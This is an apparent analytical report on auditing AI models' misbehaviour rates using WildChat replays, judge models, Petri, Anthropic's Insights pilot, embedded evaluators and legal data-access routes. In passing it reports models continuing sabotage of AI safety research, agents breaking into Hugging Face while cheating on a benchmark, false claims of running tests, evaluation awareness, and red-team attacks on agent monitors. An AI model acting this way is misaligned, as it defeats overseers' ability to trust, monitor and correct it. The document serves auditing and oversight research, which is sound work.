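The earlier answers in the prefixes may also matter. Most of WildChat's user messages follow an answer from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so another developer's model often has to continue a conversation an OpenAI model began. Models differ in how readily they go along with what is already in a transcript. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, outside testers gave several Claude models transcripts in which the assistant had already taken small steps to compromise AI safety research. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 actively continued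 the attempt in 3% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, and two early versions of Mythos Preview in 12% and 7%.

Few WildChat conversations can be that extreme. Still, if a model is easily influenced by earlier answers, its rate on WildChat will partly reflect GPT-3.5's behavior. It's unclear how much this favors OpenAI, since GPT-5.4 also differs greatly from GPT-3.5. An auditor can get some idea by calculating each model's rate separately for opening messages, where there are no earlier answers.

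OpenAI's graders are another possible cause, because their disallowed-content categories follow OpenAI's own policies. Suppose another developer allows some violent fiction that OpenAI forbids. OpenAI's grader might flag 50 answers per 100,000 both on WildChat and in that developer's production traffic, so WildChat would have predicted the rate perfectly. But if the developer publishes a rate of 10 from its own grader, the auditor's estimate of 50 will look five times too high. That error would come from the difference between the two companies' definitions, so switching to another public dataset would not remove it.

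### Why it might work anyway

WildChat is a poor match even for ChatGPT. Writing made up 62% of its sampled opening requests. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) studied about a million messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans and found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing together make up nearly 80% of use. The United Nations University's summary of the study puts practical guidance at about 29% and information seeking at 24%, which leaves roughly a quarter for writing. The definitions differ, since Chatterji and colleagues count brainstorming as practical guidance, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

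WildChat predicted OpenAI's rates with an average error of 2.44×, even though writing is perhaps twice as common in it as in ChatGPT use. Its accuracy may therefore not depend on a close match between users, and the estimates might not be much worse for another developer whose users differ from WildChat's just as much.

There is also some evidence that people use the main chatbots in similar ways. Yan and colleagues classified the requests in ShareChat, their collection of publicly shared conversations, and ran OpenAI's moderation filter over both sides of each conversation:

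| Product | Requests seeking information | User messages flagged | Model answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 34.2% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Gemini | 38.3% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Grok | 42.8% | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| Perplexity | 63.3% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Claude | – | 2.7% | 3.1% |

Information seeking makes up a fairly similar share of requests on ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and writing accounts for 10–11% on all three. Perplexity, which is built around web search, is the obvious exception. Claude has the largest share of requests for technical help, at 17.0%, though this figure comes from only 946 conversations. People chose to share all of these conversations, so private ones may differ more between products.

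The last two columns are less reassuring, because Grok's answers were flagged about twice as often as ChatGPT's, and its users' messages were also flagged more often. On every platform, conversations with more toxic user messages tended to have more toxic answers. Two products could therefore have the same mix of subjects but different rates of hate or harassment because one has more hostile users.

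### Correcting the mix

An auditor can correct for some of these differences by dividing conversations into kinds, such as ordinary chat and coding. Let $w_s$ be the share of a model's answers that belong to kind $s$, and $r_s$ the rate of misbehaviour within that kind. The overall rate is

$$r=\sum_s w_s r_s.$$

An auditor can use WildChat to estimate accurately how often another product's model misbehaves if two conditions hold. WildChat must include the kinds of conversation in which the model misbehaves, and within each kind, the model must misbehave about as often on WildChat as it does in the product. Each kind can make up a different share of conversations in WildChat than in the product, because the auditor can weight the kinds by their shares in the product.

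This correction is called reweighting. The auditor labels each WildChat prefix by kind, replays the prefixes through the model and calculates the rate within each kind. The auditor then multiplies each rate by the share the developer has published for that kind and adds the results.

Reweighting makes an estimate less precise when a kind of request is rare in WildChat but common in the product. About 6.7% of sampled opening requests in WildChat concerned coding, so a random sample of 100,000 prefixes would include about 6,700 coding prefixes. If coding makes up 35% of the product's answers, each flagged coding answer adds 5.2 per 100,000 to the reweighted estimate, compared with 1 per 100,000 before reweighting. The auditor can avoid most of this loss of precision by oversampling coding prefixes, of which WildChat's first release should contain roughly 70,000.

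It is harder to check whether the rates within each kind carry over. A coding request in WildChat is usually text that a person typed or pasted into a chat box in 2023 or early 2024. In a current product, the user may have given the model access to a whole project and asked it to make changes. Both count as coding, but the second gives the model far more chances to falsely claim it ran tests. Splitting coding into narrower kinds, such as "explain this function" and "edit this repository", would help, but WildChat has no examples of repository editing.

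### How far the developers' mixes differ

The largest known difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's published usage statistics is in coding. Chatterji and colleagues report that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concern programming, compared with 33% of work-related Claude conversations in an earlier Anthropic study. They note that the figures aren't directly comparable, because the Claude figure excludes conversations with no possible connection to work.

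About 27% of ChatGPT messages were for work in June 2025, which allows a rough correction. Even if every programming message was for work, programming would make up only about 16% of work messages, half the figure for Claude. The gap is therefore real, but smaller than the apparent eightfold difference.

Anthropic's later figures cover all conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer website. Its September 2025 report puts coding at 36% of the sample. For February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reports that 35% of conversations involved tasks from computer and mathematical occupations, a slightly broader category. PPC Land, a trade publication, covered the accompanying figures for coursework and personal use. Together, these sources give the following comparison:

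| | ChatGPT, consumer plans | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Programming or computer-related tasks | 4.2% of messages | 35% of conversations |
| Teaching or coursework | About 10% of messages | 12% of conversations |
| Anything outside paid work | 73% of messages | 54% of conversations |

The last figure for Claude is the sum of personal use (42%) and coursework (12%). The ChatGPT data ends in mid-2025 and the Claude data is from early 2026, so the table is only a rough comparison of the products.

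An auditor who wants to use these shares as weights has to convert them first. Prevalence is a share of answers, while Anthropic counts conversations. If coding makes up 35% of conversations and a coding conversation has twice as many answers as any other, coding accounts for

$$\frac{0.35\times 2}{0.35\times 2+0.65}\approx 52\%$$

of answers. OpenAI's figures raise a different problem. They cover every model on the consumer plans, whereas the production rates from Williams and colleagues cover only the Thinking models, whose users may bring harder tasks.

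The weights also go out of date quickly. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%. Chatterji and colleagues attribute this mainly to existing users changing what they used ChatGPT for. On Claude.ai, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations between two of Anthropic's reports, partly because the later sample overlapped with school holidays. An auditor who applied term-time weights to the holidays would overestimate the rate of any failure that occurs mostly in homework.

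The mix of uses may also differ between a developer's products. Anthropic says that some coding has moved from Claude.ai to its API, where Claude Code accounts for much of the traffic. Coding's share of use could therefore fall on the website while rising across all of Anthropic's products. The June edition of the same series (Anthropic, 2026) reports monthly results separately for the API and for Claude conversations, which include chat and Cowork. An auditor can use such figures to match the weights to the product and month being audited.

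### Production rates and standardised rates

Even with perfect data, a fair comparison between developers requires a choice about whose conversations to use. Suppose model A fails in 20 of every 100,000 answers in chat and 200 in coding, while model B fails in 30 and 100. A has more programmers than the public proxy does, and B has more still:

| Mix of answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
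| Public proxy: 90% chat, 10% coding | 38 | 37 |
| A's users: 80% chat, 20% coding | **56** | 44 |
| B's users: 30% chat, 70% coding | 146 | **79** |

The bold figures are the models' failure rates in production. The two models are practically tied on the proxy, but in production B fails about 40% more often than A. Yet B would fail less often than A if both served A's users, and much less often if both served B's. B's production failure rate is higher only because its users do so much coding.

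Model B's production failure rate is 79 per 100,000, which is 23 higher than model A's rate of 56. Giving A's users model B would lower their rate by 12, to 44. Changing from A's users to B's would then raise the rate by 35, to 79. Model B is therefore safer for both groups, even though its users see more failures, and an auditor who reported only that B fails more often would be wrong about which model is safer.

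If the two conditions hold, an auditor can recover the production rates of 56 and 79 by reweighting the proxy results. But if B's real coding tasks are longer than the proxy's and B fails in 300 of every 100,000 of them instead of 100, its production rate is 219. The reweighted estimate is still 79, too low by a factor of 2.8, even though the auditor used the right shares.

A *standardised rate* applies one common mix to every model, as the first row does. Demographers do something similar when they compare death rates between a country with many old people and one with few. The result depends on the common mix. A and B have equal rates when coding makes up one eleventh of answers, or about 9%. A looks better when coding's share is lower, and B when it is higher. The proxy's 10% is so close to this point that readers can learn little about either model from the apparent tie. Publishing the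 rate for each kind of conversation as well would let readers see that A is better at chat and B at coding.

Production rates suit audits of harm, such as a regulator's estimate of how many people a product misleads each month, or a check on whether a developer's safeguards work for its actual users. Standardised rates suit comparisons between models, or between versions of one model whose users have changed. A hospital choosing between models should use its own mix of tasks rather than either developer's, since a model's record with programmers may be a poor guide to how well it summarises patient notes.

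Standardising can also hide a risk that a developer is partly responsible for. If a company advertises its chatbot as a companion for lonely people, it will attract more conversations in which the model might encourage emotional dependence. A common mix would remove most of those conversations from the comparison, even though the company sought them out.

### OpenAI's comparison of 15 models

Sheahan and Carroll compared developers on the same prompts by sending 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers, including OpenAI, through the models' APIs. Developers disagree about what content to allow, so Sheahan and Carroll didn't apply OpenAI's usual categories. They instead asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each answer contained any behaviour it considered misaligned. The judge answered yes or no, gave a short reason and described any problem it found. Each model's score was the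 share of its answers in which the judge found a problem.

Sheahan and Carroll had no production data from the other developers, so they compared their ranking with one from Petri, an open-source testing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. Petri uses simulated conversations rather than real ones. An "auditor" model receives a short description of a scenario, such as a shopping assistant for the dark web, and acts it out with the model under test, playing the user and inventing the results of any tools. A "judge" model then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or help with a crime. The Petri scores came from a chart in Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026), which calls this kind of automated auditing "very imperfect" but the best measure of alignment so far.

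Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and the rank correlation was 0.973. Of the 55 possible pairs of models, 53 were in the same order. Assuming no ties, these figures mean that one model was two places higher or lower in one ranking than in the other, and the remaining ten were in the same relative order.

These two very different tests agree closely, but neither measures how often a model misbehaves in production, so their agreement can't show that WildChat predicts those rates for other developers. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) says that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on how many scenarios invite each behaviour, which is "largely arbitrary". A ranking on WildChat also holds only for WildChat's mix of conversations. In the example above, that ranking would have rated B slightly better than A, although B had the higher rate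 of misbehaviour in production.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement but don't know which is right. WildChat may reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also shows up in Petri's high-stakes scenarios, or Petri's overall scores may largely reflect ordinary weaknesses, such as making things up, following instructions badly or refusing the wrong requests. In the second case, both tests would measure something like general quality, and the agreement would be weak evidence of how a model behaves when the stakes are high.

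The models' release dates suggest a simpler version of the second explanation. Anthropic found that newer models did better than their predecessors on most of Petri's measures, and Sheahan and Carroll saw a similar trend over time on WildChat. If the 11 models span several generations, any two tests that favour newer models will rank them similarly. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would be more informative. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did about equally well on Petri, so an auditor choosing between them would learn little from a correlation that mostly reflects differences between old and new models.

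The chart's missing labels make this harder to rule out. Some points had no model names, so Sheahan and Carroll inferred them from the release dates. A wrong guess would usually reduce the agreement between two rankings. But if newer models do better on both tests, a model matched by date will rank roughly where it should even if the name is wrong.

The yes-or-no question also counts serious and trivial failures equally. A model that often overstates its confidence would rank below one that rarely errs but occasionally gives working instructions for a weapon. With 10,000 prompts, the detection floor is about 30 per 100,000, so the scores depend almost entirely on common failures, and an auditor can't use them to compare developers on rare ones.

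### Judges that share a developer

GPT-5.4 judged all the developers' models, including OpenAI's. It wasn't told which model had written each answer, but it had probably learned many of the same standards as OpenAI's other models, so it might overlook failures it shares with them. Sheahan and Carroll describe this as a possible case of a model "marking its own homework" and say that Petri may give a more balanced view of competitors' models.

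They repeated the judging with o3, an older OpenAI model. The two judges' rankings of all 15 models had a correlation of 0.971, and only five of the 105 pairs changed order. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on one judge's quirks, but both judges could still share a preference for OpenAI's models. The 0.971 measures agreement between the two judges, so it isn't a second confirmation of the agreement with Petri.

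Anthropic ran a similar check on its internal audit, using first Claude Opus 4.6 and then Mythos Preview as both investigator and judge. It found no sign that either model favoured itself. Because the judges and the models they scored were all Claude models, the check could detect Mythos Preview favouring itself over Opus 4.6, but not Claude models favouring Claude over GPT.

Petri 2.0 reduces this problem by averaging the scores of three judges, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. If each judge scored its own developer's models 30% too low and all others correctly, the average for those models would be only 10% too low. A developer with no judge on the panel would still be at a disadvantage, such as xAI, whose Grok 4 was also tested and would have no judge scoring it too low.

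Auditors can look for this bias by having judges from several developers score the same answers. Suppose an OpenAI judge flags 2% of OpenAI's answers and 6% of Anthropic's, while an Anthropic judge flags 3% and 4% respectively. The OpenAI judge is more lenient than the Anthropic judge towards OpenAI's models and stricter towards Anthropic's, so at least one of them treats the two developers differently. To find out which, the auditor needs people to label a sample of the answers without knowing which developer's model wrote them.

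Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI, so that others will see its results as neutral. Petri's third version has an add-on for running tests with a model's real system prompt and surrounding software. Neither change gives an auditor the production rates needed to check WildChat.

### A test that another developer could run

Another developer could repeat OpenAI's experiment by replaying WildChat through a model it has released and comparing the failure rates with those in its own production traffic. Anthropic has some of what it would need, since it already classifies users' conversations and has replayed internal Claude Code sessions. But those sessions were private and had gone wrong, so replaying them doesn't show how well a public dataset would predict Claude's ordinary failure rates.

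With a few extra steps, the developer could find out why WildChat worked well or badly. If reweighting WildChat to match the developer's own mix of requests removed most of the error, the main problem would be that its users ask for different things. If the error was much smaller for opening messages than for later ones, even after allowing for subject, the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would be a likely cause. Labelling both sets of answers with a second grader built on different policies would show how much the result depends on one company's definitions.

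The choice of developer would matter too, because a product much like ChatGPT would be an easy test. Coding is several times as common in Claude.ai as in ChatGPT. If WildChat's average error were still near 2.44× for Claude.ai, auditors would have much better grounds for using WildChat to audit models whose developers have published no such comparison.

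## Ways for outsiders to work with private traffic

An auditor wouldn't need WildChat if they could count failures in Claude's own traffic, which doesn't require a copy of the logs. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups study its users' conversations without reading any of them. Anthropic and OpenAI later agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies. How independent such work is depends on who chooses the question, who draws the sample, who sees the text, what information leaves the company and who may publish.

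### Why developers keep their logs

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and developers promise to limit who can read these conversations. Deleting names isn't enough to keep that promise, because a conversation that mentions a small town, an unusual job and a lawsuit may still identify its author. Developers also can't take back a log once they have shared it.

Each organisation that holds a copy of the conversations gives thieves another target. According to *How we protect confidential information* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. Attackers still stole one of its API keys in March 2026. METR (2026) traces the theft to a researcher's AI-written app that had silently stopped checking who was logging in. The key gave access only to public models,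 and METR believes the attackers saw no sensitive data. If attackers stole a million conversations instead, no one could reverse the theft the way METR could cancel the key.

Developers also have commercial and legal reasons not to share logs. Logs can contain system prompts, raw chains of thought and business customers' plans, and a rival could train its own model on the logged answers. Sharing logs might break privacy law or a contract, and a record of failures can become evidence in court. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) observes that many developers hesitate to give evaluators deep access because of concerns about system security. It argues that evaluators need privacy too. A developer that saw an evaluator's tests could train its model to pass them.

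Most of these objections are much weaker when only totals leave the company. Nobody can learn anything about an individual user from a rate of 259 failures per 100,000 answers, and it contains no text for a rival to train on. Totals can still endanger privacy when they describe very few people. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of learning something sensitive about the members of one recognisable religious congregation. A total could also expose a trade secret if its label described a company's unannounced product.

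A single number can support a lawsuit against a developer, but keeping it secret for that reason protects the developer rather than its users. Anthropic's list of privacy harms excludes unflattering findings, such as a finding that many users ask how to cheat on their partners.

### Anthropic's Insights pilot

Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, is a tool that has Claude read a sample of conversations and answer the same questions about each one, such as what task the user is working on or whether Claude pushes back at any point. The tool tallies the answers to multiple-choice questions. It groups open-ended answers into clusters by similarity, has Claude describe each cluster, and then drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.

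Anthropic built the tool for its own research, but its *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot in which outsiders chose the questions. The company believes this was the first time outside researchers ran public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

| Research group | Sample | Subject | Clusters edited or removed | Conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
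| Social and Language Technologies Lab, Stanford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | How people divide work with Claude | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Human Information Processing Lab, Oxford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | How users feel and how Claude behaves | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations | How much time coding agents save | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Each group designed its own study with technical help from Anthropic, whose legal and privacy teams reviewed the final questions. Anthropic paid for the runs and drew a separate sample for each group from April and May 2026, leaving out Team, Enterprise and API customers. The Claude Code sample included only consumers who had allowed Anthropic to use their data to improve its models. OpenAI's production sample has similar gaps, so outsiders who work this way may miss the same users the developer misses.

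No outsider saw the conversations. Claude read them on Anthropic's servers, and staff checked every cluster description before sharing it. The staff withheld details of how users had got around safeguards, but shared most descriptions of what those users had tried to do.

The researchers then had about 60 days to analyse the results and draft a write-up. Anthropic could review the drafts only to protect users' privacy and its own confidential information, to catch information that would help people break its usage policies, and to check accuracy. It requested some corrections to descriptions of its method but had no say over the conclusions. It has published the aggregate results the researchers received.

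The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. In early results, the Oxford group found that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed, and METR found that newer models saved more time. None of these findings is a rate of misbehaviour, but the same procedure could in principle produce one, such as how often Claude claimed to have finished work that it hadn't done. Because the rate would come from real conversations, an auditor wouldn't need to replay anything or imitate the serving stack.

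The main difficulty is checking Claude's labels. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit the description of their cluster. That test covered only the subjects of conversations, not judgements about Claude's behaviour. For rare failures, even a much lower error rate would be too high. Suppose a failure occurs in 5 of every 100,000 conversations, and Claude wrongly reports it in 1 of every 1,000 conversations that don't contain it. A sample of 250,000 would then produce 12 or 13 real cases and about 250 false ones. An auditor would normally read the flagged conversations to remove the false ones, but nobody, including Anthropic's staff, reads them in an Insights study.

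Anthropic also found that Claude tends to report a problem when asked to look for one, and that its labels can exaggerate the problem. For example, correct advice given without a caveat may end up in a cluster about "overconfidence". Anthropic therefore recommends that researchers use fixed categories, rather than open-ended clusters, to estimate how often something happens.

The researchers could test their questions on WildChat, where they could check Claude's answers against the conversations. But some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Auditors therefore can't assume that a grader that is accurate on public data will also be accurate on another developer's conversations, though this doesn't show that misbehaviour rates differ between WildChat and Claude's traffic.

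The privacy rules could also hide rare failures. If the minimum cluster size were 50 conversations (an invented figure), an auditor with a sample of 250,000 would see nothing rarer than 20 per 100,000. GPT-5.4's production rates for extremism (4.6) and confirmation hacking (17.6) were below that. An auditor could often recover the hidden count by asking a yes-or-no question and subtracting the "no" answers from the total. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy harm in itself.

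Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially after an outside test of the system's privacy. With $1,000 of Claude credits, researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published clusters. They identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. The result is reassuring about this release, though a real attacker could take longer and use better models.

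Anthropic chose the three groups partly because it already knew and trusted them. It also drew the samples, and outsiders couldn't check that it had drawn them fairly. The partnerships began in February, and by August only the Stanford group had finished its write-up. Anthropic found that the process was slow and took a lot of staff time, and it hasn't yet decided whether it can expand the programme. A developer might replace a model before an audit like this is finished.

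### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access to its staff and internal systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to admit independent evaluators on these terms, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received office space, company hardware and access to internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments without approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited kinds of information, including customer data. METR may publicly dispute a redaction, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which cites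 a TechCrunch report.

These terms give METR much more freedom than the Insights researchers had, but it's unclear whether METR can sample production traffic. The provision for redacting customer data suggests that METR may come across some, but as of December 2026 the reported terms don't include a right to read or count users' conversations.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their scope:

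| Assessor | Subject | Main material |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, records of training and tests, monitoring records |
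| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, supporting "model behavior data" |
| Goodfire | Debugging and alignment during training | The models' internal workings |

OpenAI has said these first assessments focus on training and internal use. The published scopes don't mention ChatGPT conversations, although Transluce's "model behavior data" could include some production statistics. An evaluator could therefore spend months at OpenAI without getting the data it needs to check any production rate.

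Publication terms vary. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

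thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge, because the evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can speak only to certain people. OpenAI describes them as a first phase, with further embedded engagements to come in the longer term, according to ITPro.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni added that former colleagues were afraid to speak to third parties, which OpenAI disputed. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. But evaluators often need employees to explain what a record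 means, so they will learn less if employees think talking to them is risky.

Critics also question the funding. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, while any non-profits Anthropic admits would use their own money. Anthropic (2025) also announced a joint business group with Accenture to promote the use of Claude in large companies, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial ties to the developers they assess.

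METR relies on donations and doesn't take payment from AI companies. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it still needs developers' permission to work with their unreleased models, and NPR reports that METR has acknowledged that this work and its free use of computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has also questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*.

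Developers also give outsiders records after an incident. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated how OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. This required records of what the agents did during the test, not the conversations of ChatGPT users. Such records are a poor guide to ordinary use. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI found the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup.

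A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Auditors could similarly test the graders behind a production rate by planting artificial conversations with known failures and checking how many the graders catch. This wouldn't require access to any user's conversation.

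### Computing on data that nobody shares

The Insights researchers had to trust Anthropic to run their questions as agreed. Secure computation could reduce that need. For example, an auditor's program could run in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that hides its contents even from the computer's owner. The auditor could verify that the right program had run, but would receive only the agreed result, such as the number of flagged answers.

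The known pilots keep tests of models confidential, not users' logs. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes one that used the MEL-bio dataset for a confidential biosecurity benchmark. The secure computation itself took just over a minute. Google DeepMind researchers describe an evaluation in which Google can't see the evaluator's test prompts. In such tests, the evaluator chooses both the question and the sample, and keeps the text hidden from the developer.

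With production logs, the developer would hold the text and the auditor would supply the grader. A language model would have to read hundreds of thousands of conversations inside the protected environment, so a one-minute benchmark is a poor guide to the resources required. The technology also would not ensure a fair sample, because the developer could remove embarrassing conversations before loading the rest, even if the auditor's program counted everything it received correctly.

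### Legal rights to usage data

The EU's AI Act gives its main powers over general-purpose models to regulators. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand a developer's technical documentation and any additional information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations. Neither article mentions users' conversations. The Commission could perhaps demand a production failure rate as "additional information", but a university or non-profit has no such right.

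Article 21 of the Act will let authorities request the automatic logs that providers of high-risk systems control, once the duties for those systems take effect. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, but a general chatbot isn't high-risk by default. The logs record events during the system's operation, which need not include full conversations.

Researchers have a stronger claim to data under the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 40 lets approved researchers obtain data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to public health or to children. The researcher proposes the question and the data, and a national regulator decides whether to request the data from the company. The company can ask for changes if access would endanger its security or trade secrets. Researchers must disclose their funding, protect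 the data and publish their results free of charge.

This right applies only to services that the Commission has designated, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated Bing in 2023, so researchers could plausibly request conversations with a chatbot built into Bing. A stand-alone chatbot would need its own designation. Researchers would also have to show that the failures they wanted to count were relevant to a systemic risk, which would be easier for dangerous medical advice than for a chatbot's false claim that it had checked some references.

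American state proposals have focused on the auditors. In its 2025 form, California's AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. SB 813, as drafted that year, would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems and give certified developers some protection in court. A certifier might ask for usage data before certifying a system, but neither bill gives auditors a general right to it. Illinois's SB 315 concerns outside audits of large developers. Even where a developer must accept an audit, the auditor can examine users' conversations only if the law or the audit contract covers them.

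Courts can also force a developer to hand over private conversations. In the copyright case that *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a federal court ordered the company to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, despite its privacy objections. But the publishers obtained the conversations as evidence under a protective order, so they can't use them to publish an independent estimate of how often ChatGPT misbehaves.

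## What developers would have to publish

Williams and colleagues, and Sheahan and Carroll, want other developers to test public data against their own traffic, but neither group lists what a developer should publish. The list below is an inference from what an outsider would need in order to check such a result or use it to correct a later estimate. An average error such as 2.44× isn't enough for either purpose.

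| Item, for each model and category | What OpenAI has published |
|---|---|
| Cases and sample size on the public proxy | About 100,000 WildChat replays per model, with errors by category in a chart but no counts |
| Cases and sample size in production | Rates for all 20 categories for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, with approximate sample sizes but no counts |
| Ratio of the two rates, with an interval | Missing |
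| Dates | Given to the day for production |
| Exclusions | Kinds of traffic left out, but not how much |
| Grader prompt | One-sentence description of each category and the name of the grading model |
| Serving stack | Named as the "full safety-sampling stack" but not described |
| Use of the chain of thought | Average errors with and without it |

The paper's chart of WildChat's errors averages each category over three models and doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates. An auditor who reads an error of 2× from it can't tell whether to double or halve the WildChat rate.

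The missing counts are hard to reconstruct. For GPT-5, Williams and colleagues report a sample of about 200,000 conversations and a production rate of 0.1 per 100,000 for extremist content. A single case in a sample that size would be a rate of 0.5 per 100,000, so the published rate probably came from a larger sample, and multiplying it by the published sample size gives the wrong count.

OpenAI's documents also disagree about some rates. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.2's rate of disallowed sexual content works out to 59.5 per 100,000, while Williams and colleagues report 88.7. For harassment, the two sources agree almost exactly (55.9 and 56.0). OpenAI measured the system card's rates without the safety layers around the model, which should have made them higher, so those layers can't explain the gap. Chance may explain some of the gap. All 11 percentages the card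 lists for GPT-5.2 fit whole numbers of cases in about 55,400 answers. If that was the sample, the rate of 59.5 comes from only 33 cases. Different dates or a revised grader could also be responsible, but readers have no way to tell.

Revising a grader or a test set can change a result a lot. The GPT-5.4 card reports that GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 16.3% of the Challenging Prompts about non-violent illicit behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published seven weeks later, reports 1.0% for the same model and category. A developer that changes its measurements should therefore run the new version on the old answers and publish both results.

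Developers could also help by publishing how removing personal details affects audit results. OpenAI suspects that its de-identification software caused false positives for fabricated facts, possibly more often for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4. Developers could also report how often a model's reasoning shows awareness of being evaluated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning did so in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models.

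### Calculating the ratio and its interval

Suppose a grader flags $K_W$ of $N_W$ answers on WildChat and $K_P$ of $N_P$ answers in production. The ratio of the production rate to the WildChat rate is

$$R=\frac{K_P/N_P}{K_W/N_W}.$$

For rare, independent cases, the uncertainty depends almost entirely on the number of cases. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K_W}+\frac{1}{K_P}},$$

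and the 95% interval runs from $R\,e^{-1.96\,\mathrm{SE}}$ to $R\,e^{1.96\,\mathrm{SE}}$.

With 10 cases in 100,000 WildChat answers and 40 in 200,000 production answers, the rates are 10 and 20 per 100,000, so the ratio of production to WildChat is 2. The standard error of the log ratio is $\sqrt{1/10+1/40}\approx 0.354$. Since $e^{1.96\times 0.354}$ is almost exactly 2, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1 to 4, which means the WildChat rate could be anywhere from a quarter of the production rate to equal to it.

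Most of that uncertainty comes from the 10 WildChat cases. Doubling the production sample would barely narrow the interval, while doubling the number of replays would narrow it to about 1.2 to 3.4. Replaying all 1.04 million WildChat conversations would give about 104 cases and an interval of 1.4 to 2.9. A replay of that size may be affordable. Feuer and Hegde (2025) ran over a million WildChat conversations through each of more than 50 open-weight models for *WILDCHAT-50M*. They estimate that this took about 10,000 H100 hours, or roughly 200 per model. A large reasoning model would cost more to run, and grading the answers would add to the cost.

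The formula gives too narrow an interval when cases come from the same user or the same automated prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which trains and tests models on WildChat, keeps at most five prompts that share the same first 100 characters. A developer could do the same and publish the limit it used. It could also calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling users instead of conversations. However, WildChat's hashed IP addresses identify users only approximately, and Hicke and Tomlinson treat their user-level WildChat results in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) with caution. If repetition doubled the variance from the WildChat cases in the example, the interval would widen to about 0.8 to 5.1, and the developer couldn't tell whether WildChat's rate was too high or too low.

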